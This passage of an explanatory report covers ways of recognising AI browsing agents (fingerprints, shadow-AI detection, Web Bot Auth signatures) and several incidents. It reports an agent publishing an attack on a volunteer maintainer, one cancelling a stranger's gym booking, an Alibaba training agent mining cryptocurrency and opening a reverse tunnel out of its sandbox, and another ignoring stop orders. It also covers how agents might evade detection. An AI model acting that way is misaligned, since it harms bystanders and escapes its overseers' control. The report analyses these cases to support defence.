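|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request timing | 10 | 100% | 1.000 | None |
| TLS handshake and connection settings | 10 | 74.7% | 0.725 | Gemini (0.000) |
| HTTP headers | 10 | 82.0% | 0.799 | Gemini (0.105) |
| Behaviour on the page | 7, without crawlers | 87.6% | 0.875 | Operator (0.621) |
| All four together | 7, without crawlers | 97.1% | 0.971 | Operator (0.912) |

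The combined score of 97.1% (204 correct labels out of 210) excludes the crawlers, which don't run the scripts in a page and so left no record of behaviour. The crawlers were very easy to recognise from their handshakes and headers, so without them the average F1 would fall to about 0.61 for handshakes and 0.71 for headers.

There are two reasons to be cautious about the perfect score for timing. The researchers warn that an agent's pace may change with the task, the network or a new version of the model. The test may also be flawed. The researchers computed one measure of timing, the variability of the request rate, over all of an agent's visits together. If they gave the program this figure, each of the agent's 30 visits carried the same number, and the program could have identified the agent from that number alone. It is unclear from their description whether they did.

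A website usually wants to know what a visitor is before the visit ends. After three requests, the combined evidence reached a macro F1 score of more than 0.6. Nearly all of this came from handshakes and headers, which are available at once. Timing was almost useless at that stage because three requests are too few to establish a pace, and evidence from clicks and keystrokes built up only later. The researchers suggest that a site place a harmless page at the entrance and decide what else to serve once it has enough evidence. A score of 0.6 still leaves many mistakes, so a site that blocked visitors after three requests would turn away some that it wanted.

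### What the test left out

The researchers did not tell any of the agents to disguise itself, and several disclosed that they were automated. Browser Use, Claude and Gemini named headless Chrome in their headers, and Operator digitally signed some of its requests. The agents also had no harmful tasks, since the researchers asked them only to interact naturally and forbade them to use real personal information. The experiment therefore can't show whether a harmful visit looks different from a harmless one.

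Kang and colleagues call their method "evasion-resistant" but did not test it against evasion, and they concede that it would miss an agent that imitated a person perfectly. Many of the traces they found are defaults or mistakes that a developer could correct. The public software library utls can already imitate the opening message of any browser's handshake. Imitating all four layers at once would be harder, because an agent with a convincing handshake would still need consistent headers, a human pace and plausible mouse movements.

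The human baseline is weak too. To protect the volunteers' privacy, the researchers lent them a laptop, so the program may partly have learned to recognise that laptop. It labelled all 30 people correctly, but with so few people, the true error rate could be as high as about 12% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). In the earlier base-rate calculation, an error rate of only 1% on harmless visits was enough to make most alarms false.

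Every visitor also belonged to a type the program already had a label for. On a real website, it would have to give an unfamiliar agent one of those labels. All the agents also had the same list of pages, which created differences that might not appear on an ordinary site. For example, Claude, Gemini and Skyvern did not interact with the seventh page in any of their 30 visits, and the program's evidence included which pages a visitor had opened.

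*FP-Agent*, a study from the University of California, Davis, has a better human baseline. Its 56 students used their own computers to book a flight, shop and take part in a forum on a test site, and seven agents did the same tasks in 1,000 runs each. Browser features such as plugins and screen size were of limited use because several agents used the same browser. The agents' behaviour distinguished them well. Some pasted a whole text at once while others typed it, some repeatedly deleted and retyped their text, and some jumped straight to a button without moving the mouse across the page. The study's classifier detected all seven agents, whereas Cloudflare's bot detection caught only one. But these agents also had harmless tasks, and the classifier was built to recognise agents whatever their intent.

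Other studies have tried to recognise agents in different settings. *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (2025) shows that an eavesdropper who can't read the encrypted traffic between a user and an agent can still identify the agent from the traffic's volume and timing, with an F1 score of 0.866. The paper treats this as a threat to users' privacy, since anyone on the route could learn which agent a person is using. *Known By Their Actions* (2026) tries to identify which language model is choosing the actions of a visitor already known to be an agent. *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (2026) tests how well websites' defences work against 12 tools, from simple download programs to AI agents.

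### Behavioural twins on company computers

A company can see more about an agent running on its own computers than a website can, including which outside services the agent's program contacts. In *Detecting Shadow AI*, Canale and Soulis (2026) used this information to look for agents that employees run on Windows computers without the IT department's approval.

An agent on such a computer typically keeps an encrypted connection to a model vendor and runs commands between the model's replies. Ordinary software does much the same. When a programmer installs a package with the standard tool npm, for example, it downloads files over an encrypted connection and runs commands to set them up. Canale and Soulis therefore distinguish a program's behaviour, written β, from its identity, written ι. Behaviour covers which other programs it starts and when it connects to something. Identity covers the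 names of the software and of the services it contacts. Two programs *a* and *b* are behavioural twins if

β(*a*) = β(*b*) and ι(*a*) ≠ ι(*b*)

A detector that uses only behaviour has to classify both twins the same way. If one is an agent and the other is not, the detector either misses the agent or raises a false alarm.

The researchers built three such pairs. In each pair, both programs ran the same script, but one contacted a language model service and the other contacted an ordinary service, such as the public index of Python packages. The researchers tested a detector they had written themselves. It first checks whether a program is connected to a known language model service, using a list of 184 entries, and then whether the program also runs commands. They compared it with two rules based only on behaviour. One flags any script-running program, such as Python, that holds an encrypted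 connection and has started a command line. The other applies the same test to every program.

The test had 12 agents and nine harmless workloads: the three twins, five routine programming jobs, and a script that had inherited a setting for a language model service but didn't use it. The researchers ran everything five times and counted the majority result:

| Detector | Agents detected, of 12 | Twins flagged, of 3 | Other harmless workloads flagged, of 6 |
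|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour only, script-running programs | 9 | 3 | 1 |
| Behaviour only, all programs | 10 | 3 | 1 |
| Behaviour and identity | 12 | 0 | 0 |

Both behavioural rules flagged all three twins and the npm installation, so they raised false alarms on four of the nine harmless workloads. The researchers' detector raised none. But the researchers chose how many twins to include, so the rate of false alarms in a real office could be quite different. Even a detector that raises no false alarms in nine cases could have a true false-alarm rate of up to about a third.

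The "agents" in this test were also simpler than real ones. They called the vendors' services with an invalid key and got an error each time, so no model ever chose an action. The detector caught two of the 12 in only three of the five runs. Canale and Soulis also corrected it after seeing it fail on some of these cases, so those cases no longer test it independently. They acknowledge all of this and say their test is too small to rank detectors.

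In everyday use the detector would probably miss many agents. It recognises many model services from the computer's temporary record of recently looked-up internet names. For the services in the test, these entries expired within one to five minutes. The detector is meant to scan once an hour, so it will usually miss an agent that looked up the name once and has kept the connection open since. The researchers also ran 40 scans at random moments while an agent connected only now and then, and the detector caught it in 15 of them. The detector missed an agent that ran for five seconds between scans, one that reached its model through an intermediary not on the list, and one inside a virtual machine.

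A website can't use this method at all, because it can't see the agent's connection to the model vendor.

### The same software in different hands

A fingerprint identifies software, but harmless and harmful operators can use the same software. Suppose the bookkeeper from the earlier example and a thief with her password both use Browser Use, with the same model, to fetch the same invoices from the supplier's portal. The handshake, headers, pace and mouse movements come mostly from the product, so they would look much the same in both visits. In the notation above, β and ι are the same for both visits, so even a detector that combines behaviour and identity has to treat the visits alike.

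The site could still catch the thief by noticing a run of attempts on other accounts, but it wouldn't need to know that the visitor was Browser Use to do so. Canale and Soulis reach a similar conclusion about company computers. They argue that an agent's actions there are normally ones its user asked for, so the company needs to know whether it has authorised the tool, which it can't tell from the agent's behaviour.

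Sites can still use fingerprints to set a rule for a particular product, such as a limit on how many requests it may send, although the rule then applies to everyone who uses that product. They can also detect a visitor that uses the name of a well-known agent but has the wrong handshake. How much a fingerprint helps an investigator depends on the product. OpenAI may be able to find the account behind a visit from Operator, but a Browser Use fingerprint leads only to a program that anyone can download and connect to a model of their choice.

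### How quickly fingerprints age

Neither Kang and colleagues nor *FP-Agent* trained a classifier on one version of an agent and tested it on the next, so their results don't show how fast accuracy declines as agents are updated. Parts of a fingerprint can change within days. The telecom carrier's undeclared agent, for instance, moved almost entirely to a new browser version in about 48 hours. A site that recognised it by an exact match with the old version would have needed a new fingerprint for it.

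Many agents use Chrome, so its updates affect many of them at once. Older versions sent the server a numerical weight for the importance of each request, and Skyvern often sent an unusual one, 110. Recent versions have mostly stopped sending these weights, so this clue will disappear when Skyvern updates its browser. Chrome also began to shuffle the extensions in its handshake, which undermined an older kind of fingerprint that depended on their order. The fingerprint that replaced it sorts the extensions first, so shuffling them doesn't change the result.

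Some agents are slow to update, which can make them recognisable. In November 2024 Chrome replaced an experimental method of exchanging encryption keys with a standardised one. In the Massachusetts experiment, 36% of the sessions from AutoGen and Browser Use still used the older method.

On company computers, Canale and Soulis found that the service addresses, folders and product names their detector relies on change from month to month. An earlier version of the detector reported leftovers of a GitHub Copilot command-line tool on a machine where the tool was not installed, because another Copilot product had started using the same folder. New personal agents also appeared after the researchers drew up their list.

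Kang and colleagues cite a two-year study of 150,000 people, which found that browsing habits shifted only gradually, over months. But an agent's vendor can change the behaviour of every copy with a single update, and a site that relies on fingerprints then has to collect new samples and retrain its classifier.

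## Signed requests as proof of an agent's identity

Websites would need fingerprints, which soon go out of date, less if developers reliably identified their agents. Web Bot Auth, a scheme whose main authors work at Cloudflare and Google, lets an agent digitally sign each request so that the website can check which service sent it.

### Cloudflare's accusation against Perplexity

On 4 August 2025, Cloudflare accused Perplexity of disguising its crawlers. According to Cloudflare's *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives* (2025), Perplexity's crawler used its own name at first. When a site blocked it, the crawler seemed to return under an ordinary browser's name and from a different network. Cloudflare also wrote that the crawlers ignored robots.txt or sometimes didn't fetch it.

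Perplexity replied that Cloudflare had blamed it for requests that came from Browserbase, a service that runs automated browsers for many customers. It also defended fetching pages that robots.txt closes to crawlers. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* quotes Perplexity's argument that AI assistants "work just like a human assistant" when they fetch something for a user.

If Perplexity had signed its requests, websites could have confirmed that those requests came from Perplexity. But Perplexity could not have used signatures to prove that unsigned requests came from someone else. Signatures also don't settle the policy question of whether robots.txt should bind an agent that fetches a page for a user.

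Cloudflare was not neutral. It sells bot protection, and one of its engineers had announced the first drafts of Web Bot Auth in May, almost three months before the accusation (Meunier, 2025).

### How an agent signs a request

Suppose the bookkeeper's agent runs in its maker's cloud and is about to fetch her invoices from the supplier's portal. The maker has already created two linked keys, which are very long numbers. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key in a file at a fixed address on its web domain. For each request, the agent's software uses the private key to calculate a signature from selected parts of the request. The portal can use the public key to check that the signature matches those parts, but not to create one. If anyone changes a signed part on the way, the check fails.

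The rules for selecting and signing the parts come from HTTP Message Signatures, a standard that the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body behind many of the internet's technical standards, published in February 2024. Web Bot Auth adds rules for finding the right key. This request follows a sample from Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, with shortened codes and ordinary clock times:

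```
GET /invoices
Host: portal.example
Signature-Agent: sig="agentmaker.example"
Signature-Input: sig=("@authority" "signature-agent");
                 created=10:00; expires=10:05;
                 keyid="ba3e64"; tag="web-bot-auth"
Signature: sig=abc
```

| Part of the request | What it contains | What it proves if the signature is valid |
|---|---|---|
| GET | The page the agent wants | Nothing, because this signature doesn't cover the page |
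| Host | The website's name, which the list of signed parts calls "@authority" | The signer meant the signature for this website |
| Signature-Agent | The address where the maker publishes its keys | The signer used a key published at that address |
| Signature-Input, in brackets | The list of signed parts | Nobody has changed those parts |
| created, expires | The period in which the signature is valid | The signature is not out of date |
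| keyid | A code calculated from the public key | Nothing by itself; the website uses it to pick the right key |
| tag | The purpose of the signature | The signer made it for Web Bot Auth and not for some other use |
| Signature | The result of the calculation | The signer held the private key |

When the request arrives, the portal's server reads the address in the Signature-Agent line. Unless it has a recent copy of the maker's key file, it downloads the file over an encrypted connection. It then picks the key that matches the keyid, checks the signature against the parts it received and checks the time. If both checks pass, the portal can treat the address as the agent's name and can admit, limit or block it, as many sites now do with IP addresses. The maker can replace its keys without losing that name, because it publishes the new ones at the same address.

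The server also has to record which address each key came from. Otherwise a scraper could publish its own key, then send a request that gives Google's address but is signed with that key. A server that looked up keys only by their codes would accept the signature and treat the scraper as Google.

Sometimes the server can't reach the key file. In the August version of their draft, Meunier and Major advise websites to class the request as unverified rather than invalid when this happens. A failed download is no evidence against the sender, and if websites treated the request as invalid, an outage at one maker would discredit all of its agents.

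### Copied signatures and stolen keys

The signature in the sample covers the portal's name but not the page. Anyone who copied it, for instance by running a server that relays the agent's traffic, could attach it to any other request to the same portal until it expired. They could then pass as the agent, though the signature would not give them the bookkeeper's login. Meunier and Major recommend that signatures last no more than 24 hours and that, for more protection, agents also sign the page's address and the type of request.

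Even then, the signature doesn't cover what the agent submits in a form, such as a new delivery address. To protect the form's contents, the agent has to calculate a short code from them and sign that code too. The draft makes this optional because most automated requests only fetch pages.

Anyone who steals the private key can sign as the agent on any website. The maker can delete the matching public key from its file, but the scheme has no way to alert websites, so each one keeps accepting the stolen key until it refreshes its copy of the file. The sample key file in the August draft allows websites to keep a copy for 24 hours.

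### The standard and its adoption

The IETF's *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)* group began work on 23 October 2025, according to the IETF's history of the group. It was to send its main specifications for approval by the end of April 2026 and a guide to running the scheme by the end of August. It missed the April date. Meunier and Major's draft, *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (2026), became an official working document of the group only on 1 September, according to the IETF's document history. The draft can still change, so companies that sign requests today are using an unfinished standard.

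Agent makers have only partly adopted signed requests. Search Engine Journal's *Google Testing Web Bot Auth To Verify AI Agent Requests* reports that Google signs only some of Google-Agent's requests and advises websites to keep relying mainly on IP addresses, related network records and User-Agent strings. *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Meta began signing some of Muse's requests around 12 October, about three weeks after Amazon blocked Muse. Meta did not announce the change, and few requests were signed by the end of the month.

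Signing only some requests does little to stop impostors. In the October attack on an online marketplace, someone tried stolen passwords under the name Google-Agent. If Google had signed every request, the marketplace could have rejected every unsigned visit under that name. But Google signs only some of them, so an unsigned visit may be genuine.

Tools for checking signatures already exist. Akamai's *Redefine Trust with Web Bot Authentication* explains that Akamai's servers verify the signature before a request reaches the customer's website, and the customer then decides whether to allow, delay, challenge or block that agent. Programmers have also written free signature-checking add-ons for the web servers Apache and Caddy. But hardly any of the legitimate agent sessions in Arkose's figures carried a verified identity, so these tools have probably had few signatures to check.

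### What makers disclose about their agents

A verified name is more useful if a website can look up how the agent behaves and how its maker tested it. For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, researchers at Cambridge, MIT and other institutions looked for such information on 30 widely used products. They recorded 45 facts about each from public documents, product websites and correspondence with the makers, up to 31 December 2025.

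| What the researchers found | Products, of 30 |
|---|---|
| No documented practice of disclosing by default that the agent is an AI | 21 |
| Stable User-Agent strings and IP address ranges for verification | 7 |
| A User-Agent string like Chrome's, with home or local IP addresses | 6 |
| Signed requests | 1 |
| A safety report on the agent itself, not only on its model | 4 |
| Isolation of the agent from the rest of the computer | 9 |
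| No documented safeguards against harmful actions | 9 |
| No published results from the maker's own safety tests | 25 |
| No information about tests by outsiders | 23 |

OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent was the only product that signed its requests. It also had its own safety report and asked for the user's approval before sensitive steps such as a checkout. Perplexity's Comet browser did not sign its requests, and the researchers found no safety evaluations or outside tests of it. These two cases are too few to show that companies that sign requests build safer agents.

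The researchers looked for eight kinds of safety information and found nothing public for 135 of 240 entries. A maker may have safeguards that it hasn't described. The researchers didn't test the agents, and only four makers sent substantive comments. Still, a website that verified the name of a typical agent in the index would have found little public information about its safety.

### Identifying the customer and the payment

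Many customers may share one cloud agent, and a signature from its maker looks the same for all of them. Cloudflare's *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) describes this as a loss of visibility, because the website sees only the intermediary. If one customer in 10,000 uses the agent to try stolen passwords, the website can only block all 10,000 or none. Rijo's *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* (2026) reports on a proposed remedy, the Hashed User ID, which would let a site act on a single account behind a shared agent. A hash is a code calculated from other data, such as an account number, in a way that is hard to reverse. The website would have to trust the maker to assign the codes honestly, and a blocked thief might open a new account with the maker.

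Rijo adds that a new coalition, which has not named its members, is taking agent identity to the IETF. In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a concept paper on identifying and authorising software agents, focusing on those that organisations deploy themselves. Such an identity could help the bookkeeper's employer find out which of its agents changed an address, even if the supplier never saw the identity.

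Other proposals start from payments. Akamai's *Bot Management for the Agentic Era* lists Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol and a scheme called Know Your Agent alongside Web Bot Auth as ways to verify agents cryptographically. Srinivasan's *AI Agents are Rewriting the Web's Rules of Engagement* (2026) reports that PayPal, Google and Amazon have also launched protocols for agents that buy on a user's behalf. Unlike Web Bot Auth, a payment credential can include proof that the customer approved a purchase. It would not help with tasks that involve no payment, such as downloading invoices.

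Srinivasan expects these credentials to matter in court as well. She reads the Supreme Court's 2021 decision in *Van Buren v. United States* to mean that a visitor violates the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act by getting past a technical barrier, not just by breaking a site's written rules. Robots.txt is not a technical barrier, but a site that admitted only agents with a valid credential could argue much more strongly that it had one. She wrote this in January 2026, before the appeals court in Amazon's case against Perplexity found that the user, not Perplexity, was accessing Amazon. If other courts agree, a barrier against Perplexity's agent may not help a shop when the customer using the agent is allowed to use the site.

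### What a valid signature leaves open

If the bookkeeper, the security firm and the thief all use the same cloud agent, their requests to the supplier's portal all carry a valid signature from that agent's maker. Meunier and Major acknowledge that a valid signature does not show who operates the agent, whether it is benign or whether anyone authorised the request. Reyzelman (2026), in *Intent, Not Identity*, makes the same objection to giving agents identities in general, because a site that knows which agent has arrived still has to decide whether to let it in.

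The IETF working group's charter, *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)*, excludes a vocabulary for what bots intend, ratings of particular bots, and methods for spotting bots that don't take part. An agent may also sign a statement of its purpose, but the signature would show only who made the statement, not whether it is true.

A hostile operator can avoid the scheme by not signing its requests. Most web requests carry no signature, and Meunier and Major warn that a missing signature is not evidence that a visitor is automated, human or evading anything. A hostile operator can also sign, because anyone can register a domain, publish a key there and send requests with valid signatures. When websites block that domain, the operator can move to a new one. A site that treated every signed visitor as safe would therefore be easier to attack than before.

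The supplier could tell the bookkeeper from the thief if her firm signed her agent's requests with a key tied to the firm's domain and arranged for the supplier to expect the signature. The thief has her password but not the firm's key. A signature doesn't help when the bookkeeper's own agent exceeds her instructions, because the agent would sign the unwanted change of address like any other request.

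Signatures can also reduce the number of harmless visits a detector has to judge. In the earlier example of a site with a million agent visits, only 9% of the detector's alarms were right. Suppose that trusted makers sign 90% of the harmless visits and none of the harmful ones, and that the site runs the detector only on unsigned visits. The detector then raises 999 false alarms instead of 9,990, and about half of all its alarms are right. But if half of the 1,000 harmful visits came through those makers' agents, the site would admit those 500 unchecked.

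At the present level of adoption, signed requests would raise the proportion of correct alarms only from 9.0% to 9.2%. This assumes that makers sign 2.3% of harmless visits, the share of legitimate sessions with a verified identity in Arkose's figures.

### Agents on the customer's own computer

OpenAI's Dots signs only requests it sends from the cloud, where OpenAI controls the machines and can keep the private key secret. If OpenAI put the same key into a program on millions of computers, somebody would probably extract it and could then sign requests as Dots from anywhere.

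Giving each computer its own key would limit the damage if a key were stolen, but websites could then recognise the same customer wherever her agent went. Meunier and Major forbid keys tied to a particular person for this reason. The program could instead ask OpenAI's servers to sign each request, but this would slow it down and reveal to OpenAI every address it visited.

Some agents run on one machine and control a browser on another. Meunier and Major describe how both can sign the same request, which shows a website that the browser's operator passed on a request from the agent. They add that the two signatures don't prove that the agent authorised the browser to act for it. The draft leaves delegation to a later specification.

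### Privacy and gatekeeping

Web Bot Auth makes automated visitors less anonymous by design. Someone who sends a signed agent to a medical website reveals which company's agent she uses, though not her name. Meunier and Major accept this and write that an agent that doesn't want to identify itself should not use the protocol. A Hashed User ID would reveal more. If every website received the same code for a customer, sites could combine their records to track what her agent does across them. Using a different code for each site would prevent that and still let a site block one abusive account.

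The IETF group is also considering a rival approach, anonymous bot authentication, which got 40 minutes on the agenda for the group's July meeting, as much as Meunier and Major's draft (IETF, 2026). Methods of this kind generally let a visitor prove that it belongs to an approved group without revealing which member it is. This would protect small operators and their users better, but it would make it harder for a website to block only the member that misbehaves.

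Critics of agent identity schemes also fear that a few large companies will decide which agents may use the web. The group's founders took this risk seriously. An early *DRAFT Charter* warned against new "choke points" around identifying programs other than browsers, and against barriers to new bots. The approved charter has milder wording about avoiding "architectural bottlenecks" and asks for a document on how the scheme affects the openness of the web. Critics can point out that the two people who wrote the draft work for companies with their own interests: Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, and Google, which runs both a search crawler and an agent.

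Supporters can reply that the scheme has no central registry. A new maker needs only a domain and a key, which cost far less than the dedicated block of IP addresses it might otherwise buy to be recognisable. Websites can check signatures themselves, without Cloudflare or Akamai. Meunier and Major also write that the protocol gives websites no grounds to treat unsigned requests differently.

This reply is convincing about who can obtain an identity, but much less so about which agents websites will admit. A student's agent with a valid signature is still unknown to every website it visits. If most sites leave the decision to the same few protection companies, and those companies admit only agents they already know, her agent will be blocked from most sites. The protocol can't prevent this, because it leaves each website free to decide which agents to admit.

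## Agents that did harm without a hostile operator

A website can use a signature to identify whose agent is visiting, but even the operator may not know what the agent will do next. In three cases that became widely known in 2026, one agent attacked a volunteer's reputation, another removed a stranger from a waiting list, and a third diverted computers to mine cryptocurrency. Nobody has shown that a human intended any of these actions.

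### The refused code contribution

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. In February 2026 an account called MJ Rathbun proposed a small change to make the library faster. Willison (2026) writes that the proposal was clearly AI-generated. The account's profile also had a row of crab, shrimp and lobster emoji, a sign that it might be running on OpenClaw, a free program for running AI agents.

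Shambaugh turned the proposal down. Matplotlib requires a human to take part in every contribution, and he had written up this task so that beginners could learn from it. The agent replied with a link to its blog, where it had published an attack on him of about 1,100 words. The post's URL, preserved on Longterm Wiki, includes the date 11 February.

Shambaugh describes the attack over several posts in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. He had recognised the author as an agent before the attack appeared, so he did not mistake the attack for the work of an obsessive person who might come after him. But he couldn't tell who ran the agent or whether that person had ordered the attack. About a quarter of the comments he saw online took the agent's side, mostly where someone had linked directly to its blog.

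Shambaugh then worked with a reader to collect the account's public activity on GitHub, the site where matplotlib keeps its code. The account had been active at regular intervals for 59 hours, and the attack came eight hours in. He takes this as good evidence that the agent was acting autonomously. The pattern shows that software was running the account, but the operator could have sent it an order at any time.

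Nobody traced the operator, who came forward anonymously six days after the attack. The statement appeared on the agent's blog, which shows that whoever wrote it controlled the blog but does not identify them. The agent ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts. It switched between models from several vendors, so an investigator would have had to combine their logs to reconstruct what it did.

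According to the statement, the agent was a "social experiment" to see whether it could find and fix bugs in scientific software. The operator told it to manage its own schedule and blog about its work, and usually answered its reports with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denies ordering or reading the attack. One sentence of the denial reads "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", but the context suggests a "not" is missing.

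Shambaugh estimated how likely each explanation was:

| Explanation | His odds | Some of his evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The agent wrote and published the attack by itself | 75% | It researched and wrote two long posts faster than a person could; it later apologised and attacked nobody else |
| The operator ordered or approved the attack | 20% | The operator could send messages throughout, stayed anonymous and may have invented the statement |
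| A person pretended to be an agent | 5% | No agent was known to have made such an attack before |

These odds are the judgement of one man, who was the target. They could be tested against logs of the operator's messages and the agent's activity outside GitHub, but those logs are not public.

### The place in a fitness class

Information Age's *AI agent hacks gym to book workout* relays an ABC News report about an Australian, whom ABC called Andrew, who used OpenClaw to book popular morning classes at his gym. The agent first found that it could reserve classes months ahead, although the gym did not allow this. Andrew was fourth on the waiting list for another class and asked whether the agent could move him up. It removed the person at the top of the list, which moved him to third, and told him afterwards that this had been a test.

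Andrew told the agent to put the person back, and it answered that it couldn't. Men's Fitness' *AI assistant hacked Australian gym* explains that the booking software checked for permission to create a reservation, but apparently not for permission to cancel one. This would explain why the agent could remove a stranger but not restore her.

The stranger probably saw only that her reservation was gone. IBTimes UK's *AI Assistant Hacked Gym Booking System, Deleted Stranger's Reservation* reports that nobody has identified her and that nothing suggests anyone told her why it was deleted. She may have assumed that the gym had made a mistake or that she had cancelled by accident.

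Andrew had the agent write an email to the software's supplier describing the flaw and approved it before it went out, so the supplier did not have to look for the operator. It is unclear how soon he did this. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1642* (2026) dates the incident to 30 April, more than three months before ABC News made it public on 10 August.

Almost everything known about the case comes from Andrew and his messages with the agent. He works for a company that sells AI products, and Information Age found considerable public scepticism for that reason. The supplier told ABC News that it does not discuss specific security matters. On 11 August the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026), the government's cyber security agency, called the incident an example of specification gaming, in which an agent achieves its objective through a loophole that conflicts with what the user intended.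 But ASD was commenting on the ABC report and presented no investigation of its own.

### Mining on Alibaba's training servers

The mining agent was still in training. *Let It Flow* (2025), a paper by researchers at Alibaba, describes training a language model to carry out programming tasks with tools. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks many times and training strengthens whatever led to success. The agent was supposed to stay inside a sandbox, an environment closed off from other systems.

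The firewall of Alibaba's cloud service reported a burst of security violations from the company's training servers. The servers were probing the internal network, and some of their traffic looked like cryptocurrency mining, which earns digital money through large amounts of calculation.

The researchers first treated this as a conventional security incident, suspecting either a misconfigured rule for outgoing traffic or a break-in from outside. But the violations kept returning at irregular times, across several training runs. When the team compared the alerts with its training records, it found that the alerts coincided with episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code. The agent's logs contained the commands that had caused the traffic.

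Some of those commands diverted graphics processors meant for training to cryptocurrency mining. In another instance, the agent opened a reverse tunnel, a connection from inside the network to an outside machine that could let someone on that machine reach back in. Such a tunnel can get around firewalls because they often block incoming connections more strictly than outgoing ones.

In this case, the operator was also the affected party. It had the firewall's alerts, the agent's commands and the model's output, which are usually held by different parties. Even so, it needed repeated alerts to find the cause. The paper does not report how long the search or the mining lasted. An outsider receiving the traffic would have seen an address in Alibaba's cloud and could reasonably have blamed any of its customers.

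The researchers write that no task prompt asked for mining or a tunnel, and that the tasks required neither. They call both "instrumental side effects" of the training, but it is hard to see how mining would help an agent fix a bug. The agent may instead have found mining instructions in the public code that many of its tasks were based on. In that case a stranger would have intended the mining, though the operator would not have.

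### An operator's purpose and an agent's effect

An agent's effect on everyone its actions touch can differ from its operator's purpose. OODA Loop's *AI agent hacks gym to get its user a spot* quotes Andrew's blog: "The bot was not malicious. It was helpful." That may fairly describe the purpose, but a stranger still lost her place because of what the agent did.

His agent went from harmless to harmful within one errand. It looked for a class, broke the limit on advance bookings and cancelled someone else's place, all on the same booking system and for the same user. If the gym had sorted agents into good and bad on arrival, it would have judged this one before it did anything wrong. The agent's fingerprint would probably have been the same throughout, and a signature would have stayed valid.

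Andrew's second request was not entirely harmless, though, because someone can move up a waiting list only if a person ahead leaves or loses a place. Information Age reports that he asked whether the agent could move him up, while Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* reports that he asked it to do so. The difference matters because an agent could answer a question without touching the list.

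In the matplotlib case, sorting agents in advance didn't prevent the harm. Shambaugh correctly identified the visitor as an agent and refused its code, and the refusal set off the attack. The agent published the attack on its own blog, where matplotlib's rules did not apply.

A check on the harmful action itself would have worked better at the gym. If the software had checked that the reservation belonged to the account cancelling it, the stranger would have kept her place. The same check would stop a person or an ordinary script. At Alibaba, the firewall flagged the traffic because of how it looked, before anyone knew that an agent was responsible. Such a check is harder to devise for a blog post, because a program would have to judge whether an accusation against a named person was true and fair.

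*Rogue AI is already here* (Krueger, 2026) draws a much broader conclusion from the matplotlib and mining cases and a third, in which the agent of Summer Yue, an AI safety director at Meta, deleted her emails in bulk. Krueger, an AI researcher who campaigns for a halt to advanced AI development, calls them a pattern of three incidents in three weeks. But he was writing on 27 March, more than six weeks after the attack on Shambaugh, and the Alibaba paper dates from December 2025. The cases are also not evidence of rogue agents in the sense used here, meaning agents outside any human's control. Rathbun's operator and Andrew could still instruct their agents, and the Alibaba team still ran the training.

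### Whether the operators were simply negligent

One could object that these are ordinary cases of negligence. Someone who leaves a powerful machine running unattended is to blame for the damage, whatever the machine was for. In The Star's *OpenClaw user says AI went rogue, highlighting risks of agents* (2026), OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, similarly attributes the main earlier security breaches to users who do not read the program's guidelines, though he concedes that no set-up is perfectly secure.

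The case for negligence is strongest against Rathbun's operator, who told the agent not to ask before responding and left it running for six days after the attack. The agent's personality file, which OpenClaw gives the model as a description of its character, called it a "scientific programming God" and told it not to "stand down". But the file also told it not to be an "asshole", and Shambaugh found no sign of the usual tricks for getting around a model's safety training. He thinks the operator wrote some of the combative lines and the agent added others, since OpenClaw lets an agent edit its own file. The operator claims not to know when "Don't stand down" was added. If the agent added it, the operator was careless in not checking a file the agent could edit.

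Andrew could have required the agent to ask before it changed anything, as ASD recommends, but this would have helped only if he understood what he was approving. He could not have known from a request to cancel "reservation 48213", for example, that the reservation was a stranger's. The booking software's supplier was arguably careless too, because it had left the hole open to everyone. At Alibaba, the training servers could connect to outside machines, a familiar kind of security failure, although the researchers had no obvious reason to expect mining.

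Yue's case is harder to explain as carelessness. According to Krueger, she had told her agent not to act without her approval, and it ignored her repeated instructions to stop. Someone could still argue that she was careless, because a written instruction is a weak safeguard and she should not have given the agent permission to delete emails.

The three Australian computer offences that IBTimes UK considers in Andrew's case all require proof that the person knew the access or change was unauthorised, so negligence would not be enough for a conviction. No charges have been reported.

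An agent that does harm can still have a harmless purpose, even if its operator was negligent. How much of this harm comes from careless operators is disputed. If they cause nearly all of it, a site could prevent most of it by admitting only agents with proven safeguards. That would help very little if careful operators' agents do harm almost as often.

The best evidence in each case would be the operator's messages to the agent, the agent's permissions, and every earlier version of its instructions. Shambaugh asked for the history of Rathbun's personality file for this reason. In the Alibaba case, it would help to know everything the agent had read before it started mining.

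Researchers could test how much of the harm negligence explains by giving the same errand to many copies of an agent, some set up carefully and others carelessly. If 50 of 1,000 careless runs harmed someone but only one of 1,000 careful runs did, negligence would explain most of the harm. It would explain very little if 45 of the careful runs also harmed someone. Researchers can't calculate these rates from three reported incidents, because nobody counted the similar agents that finished their errands without trouble.

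The Cequence experiment described earlier comes closest to such a comparison. Agents attempted something outside their task in 44% of runs when only logins and fixed permissions limited them, and in 1% when a program compared each action with a job description. This suggests that operators can prevent much of this behaviour. But the safeguard was Cequence's own prototype, and an attempt to exceed a task doesn't necessarily harm an outsider. Most people also wouldn't think to set up such a safeguard before asking an agent to book a fitness class.

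## An espionage campaign found in a model vendor's logs, 2025

Andrew's agent harmed a stranger on an errand he thought was harmless. The operators in this next case intended to steal, and they had to hide this from the model that did most of the work. In mid-September 2025 Anthropic, the vendor of the Claude models, noticed suspicious use of Claude Code, its coding agent. It traced the activity to a group it named GTG-1002 and concluded with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the group.

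### Thirty targets and ten days

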